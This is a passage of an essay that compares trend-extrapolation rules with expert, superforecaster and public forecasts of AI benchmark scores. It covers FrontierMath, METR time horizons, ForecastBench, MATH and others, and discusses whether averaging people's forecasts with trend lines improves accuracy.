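FrontierMath has just enough dated scores to try the rules. The table gives forecasts for September 2026 from the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%. The growth rate depends on which score is used for December 2024: the 2% from before o3, OpenAI's 24% for o3, or Epoch AI's 18.7% for the same model.

| Rule | Starting from 2% | Starting from 18.7% | Starting from 24% |
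|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Drift (straight line) | 70% | 57% | 53% |
| Straight line in logits | 91% | 61% | 55% |

The outcome was 94%. Every rule was too low, and the last-value forecast was the worst. The logit rule came close when it started from 2%, but a careful forecaster would have had reasons not to start there. Most of the rise from 2% came within weeks, on a benchmark barely a month old, and people who had adjusted to that jump in early 2025 then forecast too high. The fairest starting point is 18.7%, because Epoch AI also measured the 40.7%. Starting there, the logit rule was 33 points too low.

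Todd's forecast of 32% was 62 points too low, but the rules have an advantage in this comparison because they use four more months of data. Still, Todd's forecast was only 8 points above the score OpenAI had announced eight months earlier, even though it was for a date two years after that announcement.

### Panel forecasts made in 2026

More recent panel forecasts have also been cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, a stricter version of the usual measure, for the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

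Starting from 1.5 hours, the old long-run trend of doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year, which equals the experts' median. Doubling every 4.3 months, Moss's estimate for recent models at 50% success, gives 5.8 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours and considers that forecast on track.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), scores AI models on forecasting real events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated a linear improvement of about 0.016 a year and projected that the best models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

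Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that when LEAP asked when AI would reach parity on the same benchmark, superforecasters gave 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that FRI announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity. The straight-line forecast was therefore a few months too late, and the superforecasters' forecast was more than a year too late.

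Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the outcome in *Not So Fast*, objecting that FRI compares improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The objection matters more for the claim that AI now equals working superforecasters than for the comparison between the straight line and the panellists, because they all predicted results on the same benchmark. AI agents also do well against people in live competition, and held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026.

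### What people can foresee

The main argument for using human judgement is that people know about things that past scores do not reflect, such as a new training method, upcoming regulation or a benchmark that is nearly saturated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, and expects city-by-city regulation to slow adoption.

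Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH is the clearest success for this kind of reasoning. Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of these improvements happened. Steinhardt forgot that larger models would also be trained on more data, so the total was more accurate than some of the estimates behind it. The Hypermind forecasters had also predicted a sharp rise. In 2021, when the best MATH score was 6.9%, they forecast a score above 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Scores passed 50% three years earlier than they had forecast.

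People have been less reliable at forecasting saturation. Some expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly to about 90% and then stall because of flawed problems, but scores had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82, which a logit rule with the right ceiling can't do.

Inside knowledge also misled forecasters on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, while others relied on the benchmark's difficulty and ignored the trend in scores.

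Almost nobody foresaw the largest break, which came in September 2026 when OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2027, and Todd gave 7%. Simple rules can't be compared here because there were no past values to extend, so forecasters could only use judgement.

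Adding a fixed correction to every expert forecast would be risky because the direction of the error could change again. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions from 2021 that found weak evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting too much progress.

### Averaging people with a trend

FRI's tournament supports averaging many people's forecasts, but the institute did not report averaging those forecasts with a trend line. The cases above allow a rough check of that combination.

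Averaging forecasts is most useful when the outcome falls between them. On MATH in 2023, the average of the last-value and logit-rule forecasts was 72%, close to the actual 69.6%. Averaging Steinhardt's forecast of about 70% with the logit-rule forecast would have made it less accurate by raising it above 80%.

In 2025 and 2026, most outcomes were higher than both people and trends had predicted. For the 80% time horizon, averaging the experts' 3.4 hours with the recent trend's 5.8 gives 4.6, which is closer to Todd's 6 hours than the experts' forecast but further than the trend's. On ForecastBench, averaging the superforecasters' date with the straight line's would have given a less accurate forecast than the line alone. On FrontierMath, even averaging Todd's 32% with a perfect score would have given only 66%.

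Averaging would thus have protected a forecaster from relying only on a cautious panel, though it would have been somewhat less accurate than the recent trend. Forecasters can now add AI systems to the average. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to find out how far this holds for other kinds of question. If AI systems rely on the same slow historical trends as the panels, their errors will be correlated with the panels' errors, and averaging will remove little of the error.
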